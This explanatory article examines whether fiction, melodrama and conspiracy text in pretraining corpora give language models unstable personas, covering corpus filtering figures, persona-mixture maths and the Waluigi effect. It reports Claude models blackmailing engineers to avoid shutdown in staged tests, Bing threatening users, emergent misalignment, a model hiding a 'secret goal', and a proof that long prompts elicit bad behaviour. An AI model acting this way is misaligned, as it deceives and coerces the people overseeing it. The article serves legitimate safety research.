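# Fiction, melodrama and conspiracy text in pretraining data as a source of unstable model personas

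## Background: how a language model comes to have a character

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, largely from the public internet, which includes novels, screenplays, fan fiction, forum arguments and conspiracy tracts as well as encyclopaedias, news and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further to behave like a polite and helpful assistant. Some researchers suspect that models also learn characters from the more lurid writing, such as villains, jilted lovers, paranoiacs and rebellious machines, and that the further training only partly hides them. On this view, a dramatic prompt, a long conversation or a small amount of additional training can bring out one of those characters. Most of the research concerns text about AI itself. Much less of it covers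 ordinary fiction, and conspiracy writing has received the least study.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers split text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and train the network on trillions of them to give a high probability to the token that comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token after any n tokens of context. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats.

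After pretraining, a model is a base model. It has no particular role and continues whatever text it is given, whether that is a recipe or a ransom note.

Developers often add a shorter stage, midtraining, at the end of pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and better selected body of text, so midtraining is a convenient stage for adding chosen kinds of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention in *The Persona Selection Model* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used a separate phase of this sort for material about AIs that behave admirably.

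The remaining stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant. A base model can act as a crude assistant even without them. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 researchers gave a base model a script of fourteen conversations in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully, added a user's question, and let the model write the Assistant's next line. The model was still only continuing a document in which one speaker was helpful. Post-training builds that speaker into the network, so the script is no longer needed. Developers fine-tune the model on example dialogues, train it on people's preferences between replies, and use reinforcement learning to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

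### Why a text predictor has to model characters

Accurate prediction requires more than knowledge of grammar. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which only a predictor that can multiply will reliably continue. They make the same argument about people. In one story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. It also needs some representation of the implied author, who has a certain kind of story in mind.

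To predict dialogue in fiction or posts in a forum thread, a language model has to track who is speaking, because characters and posters differ in style, temper and grievances. A model that predicted the same next line for a blackmailer in a thriller and a vicar in a village comedy would be wrong about at least one of them. Pretraining therefore favours networks that distinguish between such speakers.

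A persona is a character with consistent traits, values and manner that a model can write as. The term does not imply an inner life. Shanahan and colleagues go further and deny that a base model has any authentic voice beneath its roles. The Assistant is the persona that developers try to make the default in conversations with users, but the same network can also write other characters.

The pretraining prior is the behaviour a model predicts for a given kind of character from pretraining alone. If a base model continues a scene in which a ship's computer learns that the crew will disconnect it, the continuation will depend on what computers in that position do in the corpus, including HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When the behaviour is aligned or misaligned, meaning good or bad by the developers' standards, researchers call the prior an alignment prior.

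### The claim as a chain

The suspicion about lurid text is really four claims, and each depends on the one before it:

1. The pretraining corpus contains extreme characters in quantity: homicidal computers, obsessive lovers, people who see a plot behind every event.
2. From this text the model learns to write as such characters, in their own voice.
3. Post-training makes the Assistant the default and leaves the ability to write as the others in place.
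4. Some condition, in use or in later training, brings one of the others out where the Assistant ought to be.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A model that writes a convincing villain when a novelist asks for one has clearly learned the character, but this doesn't show that it will act like that villain when a user asks about tax returns.

Strange behaviour does not by itself show that pretraining text shaped a model's character, because it can have other causes. In staged tests, Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with three possible explanations. The training meant to produce good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing; other parts of post-training, aimed at capabilities, might have generalised badly; or the safety training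 might have had gaps, in which the model fell back on its pretraining prior. Only the third explanation traces the behaviour to the corpus, and researchers would still have to show which text was responsible.

### Text about AIs, other fiction, and conspiracy writing

Writing about AIs can influence the Assistant in a way that other text does not. Marks and colleagues point out that the model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Everything in the corpus about how AIs behave then becomes relevant to how the Assistant should behave, and much of it comes from fiction about AIs such as the Terminator.

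Besides science fiction, this category includes news, forum speculation, safety research and the recorded conversations of older chatbots. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude 4 in which, during training, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research. This probably happened because transcripts of that research, which were not written as fiction, were public and had entered the training data.

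Crime novels, romances, horror and melodramatic forum threads are mostly about people, and nothing in post-training identifies the Assistant as one of their characters. If such text matters, it presumably works through similarities in tone and situation. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a conversation that comes to resemble a love triangle, which can lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover. This mechanism is plausible, but it differs from the way stories about rogue AIs could affect the Assistant, since the label "AI" ties those stories to it. An experiment in which stories about rogue AIs make an AI assistant behave worse therefore gives little reason to expect the same from vampire romances.

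Unlike fiction and melodrama, most conspiracy writing takes the form of sincere testimony. A novel usually contains signs that its characters are invented, and often signs of which one is the villain. From conspiracy posts, a model could pick up the voice of an author who is suspicious and certain and feels under attack. It could also pick up false beliefs, but that is a separate problem, because a model can repeat a falsehood about vaccines while keeping the Assistant's usual pleasant persona.

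There is little direct evidence that fiction, melodrama and conspiracy text in pretraining data make model personas unstable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) discusses the blackmail case, then raises the question of what else a model has learned from a corpus that also contains conspiracy theories and records of cruelty. The question is fair, but research on stories about AIs cannot answer it.

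### What counts as an unstable persona

A model's default persona is unstable if another persona replaces it when the prompt changes, over a long conversation, or after a small amount of further training. These failures have different mechanisms and need different remedies.

Persona drift is gradual movement away from the Assistant character within one conversation. Shanahan and colleagues explain that it can happen because the initial description of the character is short and every later turn is added to the context from which the model predicts. These turns extend or overwrite the description, so a user can steer the chatbot into another role, deliberately or without noticing. Their example is the version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4 in February 2023, which threatened one user with blackmail and professed love to another in widely reported conversations. Starting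 a new conversation removes the drift because the text that caused it is gone.

In a situation that post-training did not cover, a model can switch persona early in a task. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of Claude 4's training for good conduct consisted of ordinary chat. The blackmail tests instead had the model act on its own with software tools. The researchers hypothesize that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. A related test about sabotaging cancer research supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if good conduct belongs partly to a particular character, since a change of name should make little difference to a system that simply follows rules. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude,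 so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

Further training can also shift a model's default character. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly more broadly. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training on insecure code, expressed a desire to harm humans in contexts unrelated to programming. Because this training changes the network's parameters, the shift carries over into every new conversation.

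Some odd outputs fall outside the definition. A model that writes a murderer's monologue at a user's request is still acting as the Assistant, which is writing fiction. A blunder such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 does not require a new character either. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the limits of the network that generates the Assistant's text, and they take a similar view of the strings of gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests. This explanation suits their theory, and they offer it as a hypothesis.

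### History of the idea

The vocabulary comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that janus saw GPT models as fundamentally simulators, separate from the characters they produce. People who worried about AI in the 2010s had instead expected systems that pursue goals, obey orders or answer questions. Shanahan and colleagues developed janus's idea in May 2023, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. They argued that a chatbot's character is likewise a range of possibilities that the conversation narrows. They also said that a suitable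 prompt would lead a chatbot to play the rogue AI of science fiction.

In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularised the term self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). It is the hypothesis that text about badly behaved AIs makes the models that learn from it behave worse. Turner has noticed that many failures of real models resemble failures that people had already described online. The publication Transformer suggests that those writers may have been right, that researchers may find only what they look for, or that the writing may have helped to cause the behaviour. The resemblance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

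Three months later, nostalgebraist (2025) published *the void*, a long essay describing the Assistant as an under-specified character whose gaps the model has to fill from somewhere. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of it but objected that post-training far outweighs whatever the corpus contributes. He suggested that in a toy model with one good persona and one bad one, extra discussion of AI misconduct might move the odds by a couple of bits, roughly a factor of four, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Another commenter, Vivek Hebbar, thought this at best halved the worry and wanted research on how well biases from early training survive later training. The toy model also leaves out the case where several characters would behave equally well throughout post-training. Post-training can't distinguish between them, so the corpus may still determine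 which one the model ends up with.

The idea reached a wide public in May 2026, when Anthropic attributed the blackmail in its tests to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by The Next Web. The company's research posts make weaker claims. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for general readers, concludes that the behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had not discouraged it enough. It cites a scaled-down post-training run on a smaller model, in which the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off. This suggests that the behaviour began before post-training, but it does not show whether stories or other text in the corpus caused it. On the role of stories, Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They tested the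 idea by adding stories about well-behaved AIs, after which misconduct fell. They did not remove the existing stories and retrain, which would have been closer to the comparison that Tice and colleagues had made with models they pretrained themselves.

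## How much fiction and conspiracy text training corpora contain

In open collections of web text, stories, poems and song lyrics make up roughly 2% of the tokens after basic cleaning. Later filtering can cut that share or nearly triple it. No comparable figure exists for conspiracy writing, because the usual schemes for classifying web pages have no category for it. There are no public figures for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), notes that even developers who release a model often withhold its training data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Ai2's corpora and from research on Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of their text.

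### What web text consists of

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text separately by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the rest. Creative writing, which they define as short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the corpus, or about 3.8 billion tokens.

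The figure is approximate. The small classifier's format label matched the large model's on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident. Because the category is so small, a modest number of mislabelled blog posts would change the total noticeably.

Their "Literature" topic, at 4.9%, covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, so it isn't a second measure of fiction. Stories are classified by their subject instead. The labelling instructions give the example of a book excerpt about a first date, which belongs under "Social Life".

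A lot of dramatic material also falls outside the creative writing category. Film transcripts count as audio transcripts (2.5%), and forum arguments presumably fall under comment sections (8.3%) or personal blogs (22.9%). These shares are very loose upper bounds on the amount of melodrama, since most comments and blogs aren't melodramatic. Conspiracy text is even harder to locate, because a post claiming that vaccines are poisoned is probably classified under "Health" along with ordinary medical information.

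Books were easier to count in older corpora, which combined named sources, often including a book collection whose size anyone could look up. *Dolma* (2024) describes the original version of Ai2's Dolma corpus. Version 1.7 drew 5.3 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the final mix, from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Not all of that text was fiction. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists several trial midtraining mixes for the next generation of models. Gutenberg books made up 1.2% or 1.3% of some mixes and were absent from the others.

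Dolma 3, Ai2's current corpus, has no book collection. Ai2 lists its sources as web pages, academic documents, code, mathematics and encyclopaedic text. Common Crawl accounts for 8.14 trillion of the 9.31 trillion tokens. Novels can still get in through web pages that reproduce them, but the list does not show their share.

### From web page to training mix

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents how Ai2 turned 252.6 billion crawled documents into Dolma 3. No step specifically targets fiction or conspiracy text, but several affect them. The paper doesn't measure these effects, so the direction of most of them is inferred from the rules.

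Software first extracts the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then remove spam, adult sites, non-English text, highly repetitive pages, and documents that are very short or very long. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%. They remove erotic fiction on adult sites and may remove a whole novel posted as a single page, though a novel posted chapter by chapter is more likely to remain. They would not remove a conspiracy essay of ordinary length and tidy spelling.

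Deduplication then reduced the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents by removing exact copies, and to 9.8 billion by removing near-copies. A third pass deleted repeats of any passage within the documents that was 500 bytes or longer, roughly 80 words of English. This process leaves very few copies of a conspiracy post pasted unchanged into a thousand forums, or of a famous page of a novel, but it doesn't remove retellings in different words. Because the third pass ran separately on 57 portions of the data, a much-quoted passage could also survive at least once in each.

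A quality classifier then scores the remaining text by how closely it resembles chosen examples. For Olmo 3, those were mostly conversations with chatbots and explanations written for lay readers. The choice of examples strongly affects how much fiction is kept. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used classifiers on the same corpus, keeping about 30 billion of the top-scoring tokens each time. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, and Olmo 3's classifier follows its design with a larger set of examples. The table gives percentages of tokens, and its rows overlap because formats and topics are separate classifications.

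| Category | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext | Mix tuned for two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 9.1 |

One filter reduces the share of creative writing by about a third, and the other, DCLM-fasttext, multiplies it by 2.9. Two developers could therefore start from the same crawl, both describe their data as "high quality", and have a fourfold difference in the share of creative writing. DCLM-fasttext also increases the share of comment sections and political text, which must contain some of the melodrama and conspiracy text, although a category can grow even as the filter removes its most extreme pages.

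The last column of the table comes from topic and format mixing, in which developers adjust the proportions of each category. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests, MMLU (academic knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). The mixture predicted to do well on both contained only 0.3% creative writing. Neither test requires a model to write a story, so optimizing for them gives developers little reason to keep creative writing.

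Ai2 used a similar method for Dolma 3 and greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages. However, it sorted web pages by topic, not format, so the method could not reduce stories as a class. A short story about a laboratory computer that turns on its makers, or a tract on free energy, might well count as science and technology, and a method meant for textbooks would then increase its weight. How often this happens is unknown.

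In the final step, Ai2 discards low-scoring pages within each topic and repeats high-scoring ones. In one example, it drops the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times, which is the maximum. A polished piece of fiction that scores well could therefore appear seven times, while a rambling manifesto would be dropped, though a fluent one might be kept.

Repetition limits also explain why a small book collection cannot grow into a large part of a modern corpus. *Olmix* (2026), on the method behind Ai2's mixing, states the limit as

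qⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

where qⱼ is the share of source j in the mix, Nⱼ the number of tokens it contains, k the greatest number of repetitions allowed and R the length of the training run in tokens. With four repetitions and a run of 6 trillion tokens, a collection the size of Dolma's Gutenberg set could never exceed about 0.35%.

Midtraining narrows the selection again. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix consists largely of machine-written mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning. It has no fiction source, so any remaining stories are mostly in the ordinary high-scoring web pages that make up 22.5% of the mix.

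### Two broader counts

Researchers who study model behaviour have produced two other useful numbers. Neither measures how much fiction or conspiracy text a corpus contains, though people may read them that way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of models trained with and without writing about AI. To filter out most of this writing, they built a blocklist that catches general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of a 500-billion-token web corpus and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

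This is a reasonable estimate of how much text touches on AI at all, though it is probably high because blocklists of this sort match too broadly. It counts a cheerful article about a chatbot the same as a story about a robot uprising, and Tice and colleagues don't report how much of the 9.30% involves hostile machines. The blocklist also doesn't cover human murderers, jilted lovers or paranoiacs.

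Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3. The classifier rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more, which the researchers treated as harmful, made up 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the sample.

A safety score doesn't distinguish fiction from fact. A graphic thriller and a real threat may both score high. A gentle romance will score low, and so might a conspiracy essay that calmly argues the moon landings were staged. Since the sample came from the finished mix, the 5.5% does show that a heavily filtered modern corpus still contains a lot of ugly text, but it doesn't measure how much of that text contains a character for a model to learn.

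The two percentages cannot be added together. They come from different corpora, and a story about a homicidal robot could appear in both.

### Why a small share can still matter

Token share is a poor guide to how often a particular character appears in training data. A novel of 100,000 tokens, included once, would make up about two millionths of one percent of the 5.9-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix. But a fictional character such as HAL 9000 also appears in reviews, plot summaries, encyclopaedia articles, parodies, forum jokes and newspaper columns about AI. Deduplication removes little of this text because each author words it differently, and nearly all of it falls outside the creative writing category.

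Filtering can remove stories while keeping descriptions of them. The FineWeb-Edu filter lowered the share of creative writing in Wettig and colleagues' corpus, but it raised encyclopaedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and essays and other long nonfiction from 6.6% to 13.7%. Articles about famous film villains could therefore make up a larger share of the filtered text. But the filter also cut entertainment pages, which include many articles about films, to a fifth of their former share, so the net effect on the share of text about villains is unclear.

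Research on memorised books supports the point about popularity. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer, Soni and Bamman gave GPT-4 short passages from novels with a character's name blanked out and asked for the name. The model did better on books whose passages appear more often on the web, and among modern genres it did best on science fiction and fantasy. Later work on open models found the same unevenness. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, although the models they tested had not memorised most books.

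Verbatim recall of a book is evidence that its text was heavily repeated in the training data. It suggests that a model trained on a corpus with 2% creative writing learns a small number of characters extremely well and a very large number only faintly. It isn't evidence that the Assistant resembles anyone in the book.

Popular conspiracy theories probably spread through a corpus in much the same way, since thousands of people restate them in their own words. Many of these restatements are debunkings, though, which repeat the claim in order to reject it. Counting every mention of a theory would therefore overstate how often it is stated in a believer's voice.

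### How a story loses the signs that it is a story

People can usually tell whether a web page is fiction from its surroundings, such as the site's name, a book's cover or a forum's posted rules. Preparing the text for training removes much of this context. Text extraction discards images and layout. Deduplication then strips repeated headers and footers, which Olmo 3's developers regard as having limited training value, and it can remove a site's standard notice that its contents are invented. Long documents are also split into pieces for training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so a chapter from the middle of a novel may appear without its title page.

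The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror site whose contributors write in the style of a secret agency. A typical entry has an item number, a threat classification, instructions for containing an impossible object, and passages blacked out as if by a censor. The site's banner, reader ratings and discussion page make it obvious that the entry is fiction. Without them, the text looks like an official report. Similarly, the rules of Reddit's r/nosleep, a forum for first-person horror stories, tell commenters to treat every story as true. Without those rules, a thread looks like a real account from a frightened person, with replies from people who believe it.

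A model may still recognise fiction that imitates documents, because the text itself carries most of the evidence. A statue that kills people when they blink, for example, strongly suggests fiction. When Wettig and colleagues trained a version of their format classifier without web addresses, its accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 88.9%. Those figures are averages over all formats, and most formats, such as product pages and recipes, are easy to recognise. Fiction that imitates documents is harder, and the researchers did not test it separately.

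Extraction can also remove the context around conspiracy text. It may drop a fact-checker's banner above a post, a moderator's warning or the name of a satirical newspaper, leaving only the claim.

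## How predicting text produces a repertoire of characters

To predict the next line, a language model has to track who is speaking, so researchers often describe what it learns as a mixture of characters, each with a weight that depends on the context. People tend to misjudge how much good it does to make a bad character rarer, and writing the mixture as two lines of algebra helps answer that question.

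### The mixture formula

Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation and k a persona. The probability of the continuation is

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) P(y | x, k)

and the weight on each persona is

P(k | x) ∝ P(k) P(x | k)

P(y | x, k) is the probability that persona k would continue x with y, and P(k | x) is the weight of that persona given the text so far. Multiplying the two and adding up over all personas (the Σ) gives the model's prediction. The weights come from Bayes' rule. P(k) is a persona's weight before there is any text, and P(x | k) is the probability of the text x if persona k is the speaker. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights still need to be scaled to add up to 100%.

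A phrase therefore changes how probable each persona is only if some personas are more likely to use it than others, and the change is large when the phrase is common from one persona and rare from the rest.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula with an integral in place of the sum, because a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals vary continuously. Their derivation assumes a representative corpus and fully converged training. They also compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, which included Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and task-oriented dialogues. The base models gave human replies about the same probability as their own output, as expected if they had learned the real spread of speakers. The post-trained versions gave their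 own output a very high probability and human replies a much lower one, which is consistent with a mixture that has narrowed towards a single voice. The result covers ordinary talk, not the speech of villains or conspiracy theorists.

The formula is an idealisation. It describes how a model's output depends on its input, and nobody has found a list of personas with weights in a network's code or parameters. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) also divides behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, and calls this a functional decomposition that doesn't require two separate parts in the network. Behaviour can also be divided into personas in more than one way. A sarcastic villain could count as one persona or as a blend of two, and the predictions would be the same.

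### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has only two personas. The Assistant has a starting weight of 98%, and a "story-AI", a scheming computer of the kind found in thrillers, has 2%. A prompt mentions a secret memo, a shutdown at midnight and an engineer with something to hide. Each of these cues is five times as likely in a thriller as in the Assistant's usual conversations, and the cues are independent.

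The cues together multiply the story-AI's odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The odds go from 2:98 to 250:98, so the story-AI's weight rises from 2% to about 72%. If the story-AI misbehaves 60% of the time and the Assistant never does, the chance of misconduct is 0.72 × 0.60, or about 43%.

A developer could make the story-AI rarer, or keep it just as common and change how it behaves. The table compares these two options and also includes a longer prompt with five cues of the same strength.

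| | Misconduct after three cues | Misconduct after five cues |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 43% | 59% |
| Starting weight cut from 2% to 0.2% | 12% | 52% |
| Story-AI's own misconduct rate cut from 60% to 10% | 7% | 10% |

Making the story-AI misbehave a sixth as often reduces misconduct more than making it a tenth as common in the training data. The gap widens as the prompt gets longer. Two more cues in the prompt nearly cancel the benefit of rarity, whereas misconduct can't exceed 10% if the story-AI misbehaves only 10% of the time.

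Real remedies are harder to classify. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs might change how it expects AIs in stories to behave. It might instead add a gentle character alongside the old one, which would then appear less often but behave no better. We can't tell from the formula which would happen, and the two outcomes would look alike on a short prompt.

### What a long prompt can do

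Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. They split a model's output into a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ. If α is greater than zero, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε, for any positive ε, however small. The prompt needs no more sentences than

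(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. Each sentence from the bad component adds at least β, on average, to the log odds in that component's favour. In the invented example, each cue added log 5, or about 1.6.

The starting weight α appears only inside a logarithm, so making the bad component ten times rarer lengthens the required prompt by just (log 10)/β sentences. With cues as strong as those in the example, that is about one and a half extra cues.

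The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The mixture has to hold for the probability of a whole text, as in the formula above.
- The two components have to stay distinguishable however long the text gets, although Wolf and colleagues show that a slow decline is tolerable.
- The bad component has to remain bad after every possible prompt. A villain whom a user could talk round would break this condition.

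The result covers only the next sentence the model produces, and the prompt in the proof consists of the kind of text the bad component produces. An attacker might write such a prompt, but someone asking for help with a spreadsheet would not, so the theorem is more useful for understanding deliberate attacks than accidents.

Testing the theory directly would require separating a real model into its components, which nobody knows how to do. Wolf and colleagues instead approximated the bad component by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model from Meta, on statements typical of a disagreeable person. They then prompted the ordinary chat model with sentences from the fine-tuned version. After about three sentences, the chat model's output closely resembled the fine-tuned version's. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was about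 five times larger for the chat model than for its base model, and the researchers conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. They used short statements about personality and politics, and did not test fiction or conspiracy writing.

In a conversation, a polite refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. Under the theorem, a user must therefore supply more text to elicit bad behavior over several turns than in a single prompt.

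### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo proposed in the 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that a model playing a good character is prone to flip to the opposite one. Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. The idea relies on a familiar plot in which the loyal servant turns out to be a traitor. Such a story could plausibly open by describing a perfectly loyal assistant. In the mixture formula, P(x | k) for polite text x is high both for a loyal character and for one who is only pretending, so polite text does little to distinguish them.

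Nardo also argued that the model can flip from polite to rude but not back. A rude reply rules out the polite character, who is always polite, but a polite reply could come from either character, since the rude one may be hiding their rudeness for now. Over a long conversation, the model should therefore end up rude and stay there. The evidence was a set of transcripts in which the early Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile. This evidence is weak because people share the conversations that go wrong, and nobody had counted how often the chatbot recovered.

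The argument also has a mathematical problem, which a reply to the essay raised with two programs. One prints 0s and 1s at random and the other prints only 0s. An ideal reasoner begins with equal weight on each, generates one digit at a time and updates the weights after each digit. A single 1 rules out the all-0s program for good, just as rudeness rules out the polite character. But each 0 halves the odds on the random program, and after ten 0s its weight is only about 0.1%. Half of all runs never produce a 1, which matches the starting weights, so the model's own replies don't push it towards the bad character on average.

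A one-way drift needs another cause, such as hostile messages from the user or a context window too short to retain early courtesies. The theorem from Wolf and colleagues doesn't fill this gap in the argument, because it applies to any distinguishable bad component, not specifically to opposites. The Waluigi effect remains a conjecture. Its premise about plots is reasonable, but no controlled test in this literature shows that describing a good character brings out its opposite more readily than an unrelated bad character.

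### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues applied the mixture view to finished assistants and called the result the persona selection model. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. In their account, post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

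In the formal version, Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. When post-training rewards a reply, the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight and the others lose weight. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the context can narrow or shift. The researchers don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character, or that a model always stays in character. For example, when a user asks an assistant to repeat a single word many times, the output can decay into what looks like raw pretraining text.

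Some of the best evidence comes from how models generalise. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. It said that the United States had 38 states, though no training example mentioned states. The natural explanation is that the training made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment the same way.

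In another experiment, the same group trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. This is as close as the evidence gets to a Waluigi, since training on a good character made its evil counterpart easy to elicit. But the model already knew that counterpart from a particular film, and the date pointed to it, so the result doesn't show that good characters have a general tendency to reverse.

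The behavioural evidence is more open to interpretation. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if in a panic while playing Pokémon, and its play appeared to get worse. Developers had no evident reason to reward either behaviour, so Marks and colleagues attribute both to the human characters in the corpus. They concede that it is often unclear whether a behaviour supports their theory. A model could also pick up a stock human phrase without adopting a whole human character.

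One example concerns text about AIs. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and started its private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to hide the goal, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

The AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude an interest in paperclips. They think the model filled in a secret goal for an AI with the most familiar one from pretraining. This is persuasive evidence about the source of the goal, but it doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal before the researchers wrote that it had one. They also mention a less artificial case, in which assistants early in post-training sometimes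 express a wish to take over the world to maximise paperclip production.

A commenter on the post objected that the theory explains results after the fact. If a model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that it predicted this too, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful, and that if training on the bird names had produced a modern speaker, the theory would have had trouble explaining it. The commenter agreed that the bird result would be hard to reinterpret but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. That demand is fair. The theory predicts which way training should move a model, but someone has to judge what sort of person would write a given text, and that is easier to judge well when the result is already known.

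### Learning a character from descriptions

A model can learn to behave like a character from examples of how the character talks or from descriptions alone.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues invented an AI assistant called Pangolin. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact comes from the training data, whereas the more familiar in-context learning uses information in the prompt.

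Marks and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which Hua and colleagues trained Nvidia's Llama Nemotron on documents saying that the model adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

News stories, essays and film summaries can influence the Assistant even if they contain no dialogue. If enough documents state that AI systems resist shutdown, a model could learn this as a fact about the character it plays. The plot summaries and encyclopaedia articles that survive corpus filtering could therefore shape that character too.

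But the Pangolin experiment was a favourable case, because the statements agreed with each other, named the character and described a habit that nothing in the model's earlier training opposed. Pretraining text about AI is contradictory, and post-training discourages much of the bad behaviour that text describes. The experiments also used descriptions of AI systems, so the result doesn't extend to conspiracy tracts or to most romances and crime novels, which don't describe AI.

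### Whether the persona explains everything

If the Assistant's character explained all of an AI system's goal-directed behaviour, making the system safe would mostly mean giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether this is true, and they describe a range of views.

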